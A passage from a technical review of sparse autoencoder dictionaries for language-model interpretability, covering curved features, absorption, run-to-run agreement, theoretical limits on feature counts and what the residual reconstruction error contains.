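Even one curved feature can take up most of a dictionary's latents. Michaud and colleagues calculated the best allocation when only the most common feature was curved and all the others were single directions, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05. Of 100 million latents, about 97 million went to the curved feature, and the dictionary found only 3 million features. The curved feature is so common that the 97-millionth latent on it still lowers the loss about as much as the first latent on the feature at rank 3 million. An auditor who assumed one latent per feature would overestimate the dictionary's coverage about 33-fold.

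### Whether real dictionaries waste latents in this way

Michaud and colleagues doubt that real dictionaries are in this harmful regime, mainly because β depends heavily on a feature's shape, but they leave the question open. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, where every point is equally far from the centre, β was only about 0.05, and on some of the higher-dimensional spheres the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents. But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, the loss stopped falling once the dictionary had about two latents per dimension, one for each sign. Real features probably vary in this way, because they can be present more or less strongly. In another note from July 2024, Olah argued that a stronger instance of a feature should lie further out along the same ray.

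Estimates of α are rougher. In two of Google's Gemma dictionaries, the frequency of active latents fell as a power of rank, with exponents of −0.74 and −0.57. Michaud and colleagues translate this into an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But their formula sets the exponent to −(1 + α), so these slopes would put α below zero, which rules out the harmful regime over the ranks measured. However, latent frequencies may not match feature frequencies. A more speculative estimate, based on how language models improve with size, gives values from 0.07 to 0.34, all above the β of the hollow spheres.

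If thousands of latents shared one low-dimensional feature, many of them would have neighbours pointing in almost the same direction. In dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Michaud and colleagues found only between 10 and 100 latents that had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, and in the one dictionary they checked more closely, all of those neighbours were dead. Near-copies were more common in a dictionary for the image model Inception-v1, but they may have been plain duplicates.

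*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Across sets of prompts that varied mainly in one thing, such as a day, an age, a temperature or a colour, the activations formed smooth curves and surfaces. Moving an activation gradually from the centre of the Wednesday activations to the centre of the Thursday activations also changed the model's predictions gradually, so the model seems to use these shapes.

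They then trained five types of dictionary, with 8 or 16 times as many latents as dimensions, and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each curved feature, they added latents one by one, starting with the most helpful, and measured how well the group reconstructed the feature. The reconstruction kept improving until the group had many more latents than the feature had dimensions. To represent calendar years, most dictionaries had some latents for the final digit, each active once every ten years, and others for the decade.

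So curved features in a real model take more latents than they need. This counts against Michaud and colleagues' hope that dictionaries settle on a compact set of directions, but it doesn't show that the harmful regime is real. Whether it is real depends on how the number of latents per curved feature grows with width, whereas Bhalla and colleagues measured the size of the groups within each dictionary. Zaher and colleagues did study the effect of width. In both of their Gemma 2 models, the shape of a layer's activations predicted how quickly the error fell as dictionaries widened, while the layer's depth alone did not reliably explain it. But they measured the activations as a whole and didn't check which features lacked latents.

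An auditor who looks for a single latent for temperature may find only latents for narrow ranges of it. Bhalla and colleagues could often recover the whole group by looking for latents that tend to be active together or tend not to be. This worked for temperature, colours and political bias, and also found a feature they hadn't looked for, the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Grouping latents by the similarity of their directions did not work.

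### Concepts missing from the training text

In the allocation model, pᵢ is the frequency of feature i in the text used to train the dictionary. If a concept never appears in that text, its pᵢ is zero and a dictionary of any width will miss it. The audited model's own training data may still have contained the concept many times.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with images by leaving pictures of tench, a freshwater fish, out of a dictionary's training data. No latent for tench formed, but a combination of other latents still detected tench with an F1 of 0.80, so here too the information was partly available without a dedicated latent.

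For language models, the best-known example is refusal. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites a 2024 case study in which dictionaries trained on general pretraining text had no latents for refusing requests, while dictionaries trained on chats did. But the Qwen3 dictionaries trained on web pages did have refusal latents. Web text may include enough refusals or related material for some dictionaries to learn these latents, but not for others.

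### Dictionaries for one subject

Choosing different training text can help even when the original text contains the concept. In the Zipf list above, the concept at rank 10 million appears on one token in 20 million, which is too rare for a dictionary with a million latents to capture. If an auditor collected text in which it appeared on one token in 2,000, it would be as common there as the concept at rank 1,000 is in ordinary text.

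In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) specialized a dictionary for physics. The dictionary had 16,384 latents for Google's Gemma 2B and had been trained on a large collection of web pages. They used a sample of about 9,200 tokens of physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of related text from that collection, then trained the dictionary further on the retrieved text. Its latents represented many more of the rare tokens in physics papers than they did after further training on the whole collection. In a separate test, they used specialized dictionaries to remove information about gender from a classifier of professions, which raised its accuracy on the group it classified least accurately by 12.5%.

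They also changed the objective so that rare cases would count for more:

tilted loss = (1/t) × ln(average of e^(t × loss))

When t is large, the worst-reconstructed examples dominate the tilted loss. If nine examples have a loss of 1 and a tenth has a loss of 5, the ordinary average is 1.4, but the tilted loss with t = 1 is 2.85. Dictionaries trained with the tilted loss covered more rare concepts but gave less precise control over individual ones.

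Another option is to keep the general dictionary and add a small one for the subject. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, trained 1,024 extra latents to predict a general dictionary's residual error on a billion tokens of specialized text. Adding the two outputs together gave these shares of variance explained:

| Text | Qwen 2.5 7B, general | With extra latents | Llama 3.1 8B, general | With extra latents |
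|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 | 0.657 | 0.713 |
| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.756 |

On Russian text, adding 1,024 latents removed about half of the Qwen dictionary's error, although it added only about five active latents per token. The variance explained on general text changed by less than 1%. Retraining the whole dictionary on UN debates raised the variance explained on the debates even more, to 0.850, but lowered it on general text from 0.719 to 0.515. The specialized text seems to matter more than how the latents are added. When Koriagin and colleagues instead added 1,024 randomly initialized latents to the general dictionary and trained only those on the debates, the variance explained was also 0.774, with slightly more latents active per token.

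Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether a latent's presence depended on how often the concept appeared in the dictionary's training text or in Sonnet's, because the two texts were very similar. Koriagin and colleagues changed only the dictionary's training text, keeping the model fixed, and the reconstruction of the chosen subject improved greatly. The concept's frequency in the dictionary's training text therefore matters, whatever the role of its frequency in the model's training text.

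O'Neill and colleagues went furthest, training dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models on medical text alone. At comparable widths and L0s, these explained about 15 to 20% more variance than Google's general dictionaries, with only about 50 million tokens of training text. One of their latents responded to infectious mononucleosis and another to hair cells in the ear, while latents in a general dictionary active on the same kind of text responded to words such as "often" and "get". Part of the gain may come from the format, since nearly all of the 195,000 training examples were multiple-choice questions, mostly from medical entrance exams, that the researchers had put into a uniform layout. A dictionary trained on these might do worse on doctors' notes.

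## Why counting latents does not count features

The widest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 12 million live latents. This number would be a lower bound on Sonnet's features if each latent matched a different feature, and an upper bound if every feature had its own latent. The London boroughs without latents of their own are evidence against the second assumption. The first is also doubtful, because several latents can match the same feature and some match no single feature.

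### Splitting, absorption and hedging

Feature splitting occurs when several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent in a smaller dictionary. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes an example from one of Google's dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, which had 16,000 latents. One latent was active on tokens starting with a lowercase l and another on tokens starting with a capital L. A probe using both latents detected words starting with L clearly better than a probe using only one. Such a split does little harm to a search, since both latents are easy to find. But the dictionary doesn't show whether the model has one feature for the letter L or two.

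The same researchers found absorption while testing how well latents detect first letters. They gave the model prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations, and looked for the latent most similar to each probe. In one dictionary, the best latent for S had an F1 of 0.81, so it seemed to stand for "starts with S". But it did not activate on "short", which the probe classified correctly and the model could spell.

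A latent for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But its activation was about five times as large, so it added about as much of the S direction to the reconstruction. Setting this latent to zero changed the model's preference for the letter S far more than doing the same to any other latent. After the researchers removed the S part from the latent's direction, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect.

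With absorption, one fewer latent is active, because the "short" latent can reconstruct the word alone. The dictionary then has two latents for two features, so the count is right, but one latent misses some cases of its feature and the other mixes the two features. Absorption occurred in every dictionary the researchers tested. Their measure probably understates it, because it ignores cases where several latents absorb the feature together or where the main latent is only weakly active.

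Shi and colleagues list hedging as a related failure, which happens when a dictionary is too narrow to give each of two correlated features its own latent. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for dogs but none for leashes, and half of all mentions of dogs include a leash. The average error is lowest when the dog latent tilts toward the leash direction, so that one latent covers parts of two features. If leashes never appear without dogs and the two features are equally strong and at right angles, the best tilt is about 32 degrees, as in the earlier example where only one latent could be active. A wider dictionary has room for a leash latent, so extra width tends to reduce hedging, though it makes absorption worse.

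A wider dictionary can also have latents for combinations of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with three features for colours and three for shapes. A dictionary with six latents can have one for each feature, so a blue square activates two latents. A dictionary with nine can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine combination latents, although the model has six features. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, a dictionary could have 10,000 latents for 200 features.

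### What a larger dictionary adds

Leask and colleagues study what the extra latents in a larger dictionary do by moving latents between dictionaries, a method they call stitching. They add a latent from the larger dictionary to the smaller one and measure the squared error. If the error falls, the latent has supplied information the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had this information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

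Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, give the counts for two dictionaries trained on GPT-2 small, with 768 and 1,536 latents. They called a latent in the larger dictionary novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller one was at most 0.7:

| Latents in the larger dictionary | Lowered the error when added | Raised the error when added |
|---|---|---|
| Novel (657) | 628 | 29 |
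| Similar to an existing latent (879) | 281 | 598 |

One novel latent was active on "make sure". Its nearest match in the smaller dictionary, a latent for words such as "suggest" and "note", had a cosine similarity of only 0.35. Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10%.

The 879 similar latents represent much the same information as the original 768, but fewer of them are active on each token. Some are narrower versions of one original latent. Others resemble several original latents, as a latent for blue squares would resemble both the latent for blue and the latent for squares.

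These results are good evidence that the smaller dictionary misses information, but 657 is not a count of new features. That number depends on the cut-off of 0.7, which Bussmann and Leask call somewhat arbitrary. For Gemma 2 2B, Leask and colleagues used 0.4. A latent can also lower the error even if it blends several features, as the tests on artificial data showed.

Leask and colleagues also checked whether latents break down into smaller parts by training a second dictionary on the 49,152 latent directions of a GPT-2 dictionary, instead of on the model's activations. The second dictionary had 2,304 entries, called meta-latents, and used about four of them to describe each latent. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The one for rugby included sports, Ireland and words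 starting with R. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

The meta-latents explained 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, far more than chance. The best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 6% of another random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. The experiment therefore shows that many latents have parts in common. But the other 45% may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists, so the model may still have a separate feature for Einstein.

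### Agreement between training runs

If a dictionary's latents were the model's features, training it again from different random weights should give the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by pairing the latents of two dictionaries one to one by similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

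Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for an MLP layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, although both were trained on the same text in the same order. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The shared fraction fell as the number of latents or k increased, and rose with longer training.

Paulo and Belrose then compared nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer. On average, about 35% of a dictionary's latents had no match in any of the other eight. The nine together therefore had more than 100,000 latents that appeared in only one run, which is about three times as many latents as a single dictionary has. Many of these were readable, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An auditor who had trained a different dictionary might not have found that latent.

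Comparing released dictionaries can hide this problem. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every dictionary in the first Gemma Scope release started from the same random seed, so agreement among them may be unusually high.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reply in *Position* that runs agree much more when the dictionary type and training settings are well chosen. Their TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents, trained on the residual stream of Pythia-160M, reached an average cosine similarity of about 0.80 between paired latents. This is a different measure from the 42% of latents that Paulo and Belrose found to be shared, so the two figures are not comparable. Song and colleagues also used dictionaries half as wide as Paulo and Belrose's and selected the settings that gave the highest agreement. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU dictionaries agreed more across runs than TopK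 ones, while Song and colleagues found the reverse.

The average similarity of 0.80 also combines very different values for common and rare latents. The 33 most frequently active latents had an average similarity of 0.96 with their partners in another run, compared with 0.51 for the 127 rarest, which were active on at most 2.4 tokens in a million. An auditor looking for a rare concept can expect agreement closer to 0.51.

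Different training runs can agree on the wrong latents, because the training objective can lead every run to the same mistake, as it does with absorption. Runs can also disagree even when their latents closely match the true features. Song and colleagues trained dictionaries of 160 latents on artificial data with 80 features. The latents matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but matched the latents from other runs with only 0.77, because a dictionary with spare latents can represent the same feature in several equally good ways.

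Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied unstable latents across several models, layers, widths and dictionary types. The latents that reappeared from run to run carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface forms and had little effect individually. Together, they covered the same parts of activation space in every run, but each run divided those parts differently. In a plane, for example, one run might learn directions at 0 and 90 degrees and another at 45 and 135, and either pair is enough to describe the whole plane.

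### Readable latents in random models

Counting only the latents that people can interpret does not solve the problem. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They then scored 100 latents from each dictionary using automated interpretability metrics.

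In the larger models, the random copies scored close to the trained originals. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred. A dictionary can therefore have many readable latents even if the model has learned nothing.

The latents of the random copies still carry meaning, since a random network passes on information about which token it received. Most of them responded to one token or a few. Latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in the trained models, but not in the random copies. A random copy is therefore a useful baseline for an auditor. Latents of a kind that also appears in the random copy are weak evidence of what the real model has learned.

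### What theory allows

Theory can put an upper bound on the number of features without using a dictionary, but the bound depends on what the layer has to do with them. Storing features is easiest, reading out several at once is harder, and computing new ones is harder still. Let m be the number of dimensions, N the number of features and k the number active at once.

For storage, suppose the cosine similarity between any two directions must lie between −ε and ε. Two random directions break this rule with a probability of at most 2e^(−mε²/2). Since N directions form about N²/2 pairs, there is likely to be room for at least this many:

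N = e^(mε²/4)

Reading features out is harder because crosstalk from all the active ones adds up. If a single linear map has to read every feature accurately, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that N can still grow exponentially with m, but that m must grow almost with the square of k. Roughly, with c for a constant that depends on the permitted error:

m = c × k² × ln N

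The paper also shows that each feature's direction has to be nearly perpendicular to the directions that the map uses to read out the other features, but it need not be nearly perpendicular to those features' own directions.

A slower method, which searches for a sparse set of features that adds up to the activation, needs fewer dimensions:

m = c × k × ln(N/k)

This result comes from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. Elhage and colleagues used it as an upper limit on superposition in their toy networks.

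For computation, Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, consider a layer that takes in some features and computes N new ones, each of which is present only if two particular input features are. The layer's weights must be able to encode any list of N such pairs, and specifying one list takes on the order of N × log N bits. A layer with n neurons has about n² weights. If each weight stores a fixed number of bits, the limit is roughly:

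N = n² / ln n

Here is what the formulas give for a layer with 4,096 dimensions and 4,096 neurons, with any unknown constant set to 1 unless stated otherwise:

| Task | Number of features |
|---|---|
| Store, with cosines up to 0.1 | at least 28,000 |
| Store, with cosines up to 0.2 | at least 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Read out with one linear map, 10 active | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Read out with one linear map, 100 active | no more than the 4,096 that fit at right angles |
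| Read out with a sparse search, 100 active | 6 × 10¹⁹ |
| The same, with c = 2 | 8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Compute | 2 million |

Even the limit on computation depends on the task. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, constructed a layer that computes every possible pair of its input features. Ignoring logarithmic factors, n neurons can handle n^1.5 input features, or about n³/2 pairs. This is far above n²/ln n but doesn't contradict Adler and Shavit, because there is only one list of all possible pairs, so the weights don't have to encode a choice between lists. The residual stream can also carry features from earlier layers, so a layer may hold more features than it computes.

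### Published guesses

AI companies have published only rough guesses of the total number of features. Templeton and colleagues found about 12 million live latents in Claude 3 Sonnet and thought it "quite likely that we're orders of magnitude short" (quoted in Adler and Shavit). Adler and Shavit write that large models appear to use at least hundreds of millions of features. Olah estimated more than a billion, and Conjecture estimated 100,000 for a very small model.

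By Adler and Shavit's formula, a layer would need about 108,000 neurons to compute a billion features. That is a plausible size for an MLP layer in a very large model, so the formula doesn't rule out Olah's guess. It doesn't support the guess either, because it gives only an upper limit on what a layer could compute, and a trained layer may use a small part of that capacity. A copy of a model with random weights has learned nothing, but it has the same capacity as the original because it has the same number of dimensions and neurons.

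The limits are also too imprecise to serve as estimates. In the table, changing one unknown constant from 1 to 2 lowers the result by a factor of nearly 800 million. Allowing cosines of 0.2 instead of 0.1 raises the storage figure by an even larger factor, and nobody knows how much crosstalk a real model tolerates.

### Whether a correct number exists

Some researchers think that a model has a definite set of features, which current dictionaries recover imperfectly. Song and colleagues support this view with a theorem about dictionaries that reconstruct every activation perfectly, using at most k latents for each. If different combinations of k latents always give different activations, and the data cover enough combinations, any two such dictionaries must contain the same directions. Differences between training runs would then come from flaws in the training or the data.

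Like the theorem in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, this one assumes an exact reconstruction, which real dictionaries don't achieve. It also assumes an enormous number of activations. For n latents, that number is k times the square of the number of ways to choose k latents out of n, or about 10²⁰⁰ when n = 16,384 and k = 32. Less data may be enough in practice. In a small artificial test with 16 features and k = 3, TopK dictionaries recovered the features almost perfectly from 50,000 samples, while the formula gives 940,800.

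Paulo and Belrose doubt that there is one correct set of features. They see a dictionary as a useful way of dividing activation space into categories. On this view, the number of features depends on how finely someone chooses to divide the space. Leask and colleagues similarly conclude that no single dictionary width gives a complete list of indivisible units, and they are unsure whether such units exist. They recommend choosing the width that suits the task.

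The best evidence for this second view is that wider dictionaries agree less from run to run, although they might have been expected to converge on the true features. But spare latents can lower agreement even when a correct set exists, as they did in the artificial data with 80 features. Wider dictionaries also need more training, and longer training raised agreement in both groups' experiments, so the question remains open.

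Gerasimov and colleagues' results suggest that whether it makes sense to count latents may depend on the part of the model. In some parts, the same latents reappear in run after run, so counting them may make sense. In others, only the subspace is reproducible. An auditor could count its dimensions, but the number of latents within it would depend partly on chance.

An auditor cannot measure how much of the model a dictionary covers by dividing the number of latents by the number of features. For an audit of one concept, it matters more whether the dictionary contains information about that concept at all, in one latent or several.

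## What the residual error contains and whether the model uses it

The residual error is a vector, so researchers can study it with the same tools they use on activations. Its size alone doesn't show what it contains or whether later layers use it.

### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues tested how much of the error a linear function of the activation can predict. For each dictionary, they fitted the matrix M and offset m that bring Mx + m closest, on average, to the error x − x̂.

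The first section described a dictionary that reproduces the imaginary model's first two coordinates but ignores the third, which the model uses for French. The dictionary's error is always (0, 0, x₃), so a matrix that keeps the third coordinate and deletes the other two predicts it perfectly from the activation. Errors that depend on which latents are active are harder to predict this way, because a linear map applies the same matrix to every activation.

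Engels and colleagues studied 329 open dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted each regression on 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others. They scored it by R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. The average R² across the coordinates of the error vector ranged from 0.15 to 0.72, and it was lower for wider dictionaries and for those with a higher L0.

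Part of this success could be trivial, because the Gemma reconstructions were about 10% too short, which makes some of the error a scaled-down copy of the activation. But if the regression had picked up only that copy, its predictions would point in almost the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1 instead of the actual 0.5 or so.

A separate regression predicted only the squared length of the error, with an R² between 0.70 and 0.95. In one set of dictionaries, simpler predictors such as the token's identity or the number of active latents did much worse, except in the first few layers. An auditor could use this kind of regression to flag the tokens where a dictionary's error is largest. A wider dictionary may not reduce the error much there, since the wider dictionaries mostly did poorly on the same tokens as the narrower ones.

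### The predictable part and the remainder

The regression splits the error into a predictable part, Mx + m, and a remainder. For a dictionary of 16,000 latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the two parts were about equal in size. The FVU at that width was 0.31, so each accounted for roughly 0.155 of the variance.

At a fixed L0, the predictable part shrank as the dictionaries widened, while the remainder stayed roughly constant. If the remainder stayed near 0.155, it made up about 70% of the error at a million latents. The remainder was also roughly constant at a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, but at other layers it fell somewhat with width.

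Engels and colleagues suggest that the predictable part of the error consists mostly of features that have no latent and of dense activity, and that the rest consists mostly of mistakes the dictionary introduces. The ReLU dictionary in the first section made both kinds of error. Its error on one token was (−3, −4, 1). The 1 was the missing French feature, and the −3 and −4 came from counting Right and Forward twice. Extra latents can supply a missing feature, but they don't necessarily stop the double counting.

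To test this interpretation, the researchers trained a new dictionary on each part. The one for the predictable part reached an FVU of 0.54 and the one for the remainder 0.59. Latents from the predictable part also scored about five percentage points higher on automated interpretability. Both differences are in the expected direction but small. The second dictionary still explained 41% of the variance in the remainder, so the remainder may contain features too, although a dictionary can also explain some of the variance in pure noise.

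Another test measured how well a linear rule predicts squared length. If features are at right angles and each has a fixed strength, such a rule can predict the squared length of their sum exactly. For example, if Right always has strength 3 and Forward strength 4, multiplying the activation's coordinates by (3, 4, 0) and adding the results gives the squared length, which is 9 for Right alone, 16 for Forward alone and 25 for both. A linear rule predicted the squared length of whole activations almost perfectly. It did clearly worse for the remainder than for the predictable part, which suggests that the remainder is less like a sum of features.

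Engels and colleagues also tested the method on data where they knew the answer. They used a dictionary's reconstructions as stand-ins for activations and hid some of the latents. They added noise either to the stand-ins, to imitate dense activity, or to the reconstructions of the stand-ins, to imitate the dictionary's mistakes. The estimated amounts of the two kinds of error correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90. But the method failed when they built the stand-ins from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions. Even without noise, the unexplained part varied with the number of hidden features, when it should have stayed constant. The split is therefore reliable only if the missing features are arranged much like the latents of a trained dictionary, which nobody can check.

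### What the split does not prove

A linear rule can predict noise as easily as it predicts features, because the noise is in the activation too. If the third coordinate of the imaginary model held random numbers instead of French, the same matrix would still predict the error perfectly. Shi and colleagues also warn that predictable structure isn't necessarily interpretable.

Missing features can also end up in the remainder. In the first section's example, two rare features share a single number, which one pushes up by 1 and the other pushes down by 1. If the dictionary has a latent for the first feature only, the error is close to −1 whenever the second is present and 0 otherwise. The best linear prediction from the shared number explains half the variance of that error and leaves the other half in the remainder. An auditor of a model that relies heavily on superposition therefore cannot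 assume that the remainder contains only the dictionary's own mistakes.

Shi and colleagues point out that the R² values of 0.15 to 0.72 are averages over coordinates that may have very different variances. So they also don't measure the share of the error that the regression explains. If one of two coordinates had 99% of the error's variance and an R² of 0, and the other had 1% and an R² of 1, the average would be 0.5, but the regression would explain only 1% of the error's variance.

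A feature can be in the error even if the dictionary has a latent pointing in its direction. Shi and colleagues describe a toy experiment by Bal (2026) in which 22 latents matched a true feature with a cosine above 0.90. In a well-trained dictionary, two of them never activated when their feature was present, compared with as many as 17 in a degraded dictionary. An auditor who compares only directions would count all of these features as found.

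Some of what one dictionary misses shows up in others. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues could predict between 6% and 10% of the error from the reconstructions of dictionaries for earlier parts of the model. This share is small, but it gives an auditor a reason to search the dictionaries of neighbouring components as well.

### What an optimal dictionary can leave out

Even a perfectly trained dictionary may leave a feature in the residual error. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) works out which features it can leave there when the loss is the squared error plus λ times the total activity of the latents.

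Suppose a feature without a latent has strength s on a token, and its direction has a cosine of c with some inactive latent. Turning that latent up by a small amount z lowers the squared error by about 2zsc but adds λz to the penalty, so it reduces the total loss only if sc is greater than λ/2. A feature that is nearly perpendicular to every latent can therefore stay in the error, and a larger λ lets more features stay there.

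The calculation is different for a latent that is already active, since its activity can go down as well as up. Suppose the latent for dogs starts to track a missing feature for labradors, rising a little for labradors and falling a little for other dogs. These changes can cancel out, so the penalty need not increase. Because labradors never occur without dogs, the latent also need not activate on any new tokens. Dorrell shows that an optimal dictionary with a dog latent must then blend part of the labrador direction into that latent, even if the two features are at right angles.

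French is a different case, because text on almost any subject can be in French. To track the French feature, the dog latent would have to activate on French text that has nothing to do with dogs, which would raise the penalty. An optimal dictionary can therefore leave out entirely only those features that occur independently of its latents. A subtype of something that already has a latent will at least affect that latent.

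Extra width removes most of these omissions, but not all. If latents are plentiful, adding another one lowers the loss as long as the error on some token is longer than λ/2. No width produces a latent for a feature weaker than that, because the penalty for activating the latent exceeds the improvement in reconstruction.

These results describe an ideal dictionary with a perfect encoder and a penalty on activity, so they don't apply directly to TopK or JumpReLU dictionaries. Trained dictionaries can also leave out features that an ideal one would include. Dorrell tested the conditions on GPT-2 small dictionaries trained on web text. On other kinds of text, the clearest violations came from code, where latents for formatting responded to white space. An auditor could use the same check to see whether a dictionary suits the text in the audit.

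### Signals present on a large share of tokens

Sparse dictionaries are also poorly suited to anything the model represents on a large share of tokens. A latent for such a signal incurs the sparsity penalty every time it is active, so training may reach a lower loss by leaving the signal in the residual error, as Shi and colleagues note.

These dense signals would matter less if they were just noise. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied latents active on more than 10% of tokens, which are the dense signals that dictionaries do capture. Researchers had suspected that these latents were artefacts of training, and some had added penalties to remove them.

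Sun and colleagues trained a dictionary on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They then deleted the part of activation space that its dense latents covered and trained a new dictionary on what was left. The new dictionary had almost no dense latents. When they instead deleted the part covered by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before. If training produced dense latents regardless of the data, they should have appeared in both cases.

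The dense latents often came in pairs pointing in opposite directions, so each pair represented a single line. Dorrell's theory predicts this for a signal that varies along one line and is away from its minimum more than half the time.

Many of the latents had a recognizable role. Some tracked position in a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. 21 latents near the end of the model promoted or suppressed next tokens that start with a particular letter. Others had little to do with any particular next token but affected how confident the model was. Removing the direction of one such latent changed the spread of probabilities over possible next tokens much more than removing randomly chosen directions did.

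The latents most relevant to an audit seemed to stand for different things in different texts. One pair of opposite latents distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers pushed activations towards one latent or the other, then asked a language model judge which latent's examples the resulting text resembled. For the 11 pairs where steering worked best, the judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, but 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. A search for latents with a fixed meaning would probably miss such a pair.

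Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and some of the rest may be noisy blends of sparse features. Their evidence also concerns signals that dictionaries captured, so it doesn't show what the residual error contains. But given their findings, it is unsafe to assume that dense activity in the error is noise.

### Running the model on the reconstruction

The standard test of whether the model uses the missing part is to replace the activation at one layer with the reconstruction x̂, run the remaining layers as usual, and measure how much the model's loss increases. The loss is higher when the model gives less probability to the tokens that actually come next.

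Many papers put the result on a scale where 100% means no damage and 0% means that the reconstruction is no better than setting the whole activation to zero:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with x̂) ÷ (loss with zeros − normal loss)

Gao and colleagues reported a score of 98.2% for their dictionary of 16 million latents. But when the dictionary's reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 performed only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

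The two results are compatible because setting the activation to zero raises the loss so much. Suppose a model has a normal loss of 2 and a loss of 12 with zeros. A reconstruction that raises the loss to 2.18 then recovers 98.2%. But an increase of 0.18 is large for a language model, because lowering the loss by that much takes a great deal of extra compute. Gao and colleagues therefore prefer the comparison with compute. Other papers replace the activation with its average instead of zeros, and Shi and colleagues warn that scores with different baselines are not comparable.

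For dictionaries of the same type and L0, reconstruction error is a good guide to how much the model's loss increases. Gao and colleagues found that the increase followed a power law in the squared error as they varied the dictionary's width. The relationship did not hold in some other cases, such as when they changed k after training.

To test which part of the error matters, Engels and colleagues added either the predictable part or the remainder back to the reconstruction before splicing it into the model. Each part reduced the loss roughly in proportion to its size, with the predictable part perhaps helping slightly more. So the model uses both parts, including the remainder, which doesn't shrink as the dictionary widens.

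Like the FVU, the spliced loss is an average over many tokens, so a low value is weak evidence about a rare concept.

### Whether dictionary errors do unusual harm

In 2024, Wes Gurnee asked whether reconstruction errors raise the model's loss more than expected for their size. According to Engels and colleagues, Gurnee compared the reconstruction with random points at the same distance from the original activation. The reconstruction raised the loss more, and Gurnee called the errors pathological.

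Later that year, Heimersheim and Mendel, and then Lee and Heimersheim, replied that random points are a poor comparison. They instead moved the activation along the difference between two real activations. Engels and colleagues report that the unusual harm disappeared with this baseline.

A likely reason is that most of a random change lies in directions that have little effect on the model. If later layers responded to only 77 of 768 dimensions, about 10% of a random change's squared length would lie in those dimensions, whereas the share for the difference between two real activations could be much larger. On this view, dictionary errors resemble the differences between real activations and are not uniquely harmful. They are still a problem for an auditor, because those differences include the model's information about its input.

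### Error nodes in circuit tracing

In circuit tracing, researchers replace parts of a model with transcoders and draw a graph of how active latents influence one another and the output. Wherever a transcoder's output differs from that of the part it replaces, they add an error node containing the difference, which is the residual error. These nodes make the replacement match the original model on that prompt by construction, so the match is not evidence that the latents explain the computation.

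Shi and colleagues report how much influence passed through error nodes in a 2025 study by Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, which compared two kinds of transcoder on an 18-layer model. One kind writes only to its own layer, and the other, a cross-layer transcoder, can also write to later layers. Both had the same total size, and the cross-layer version had 10 million latents. The replacement score is the share of influence, weighted by strength, that travels from input to output without touching an error node:

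| Transcoder | Replacement score | Completeness score | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer | 0.37 | 0.78 | 3.7 |
| Cross-layer | 0.61 | 0.80 | 2.3 |

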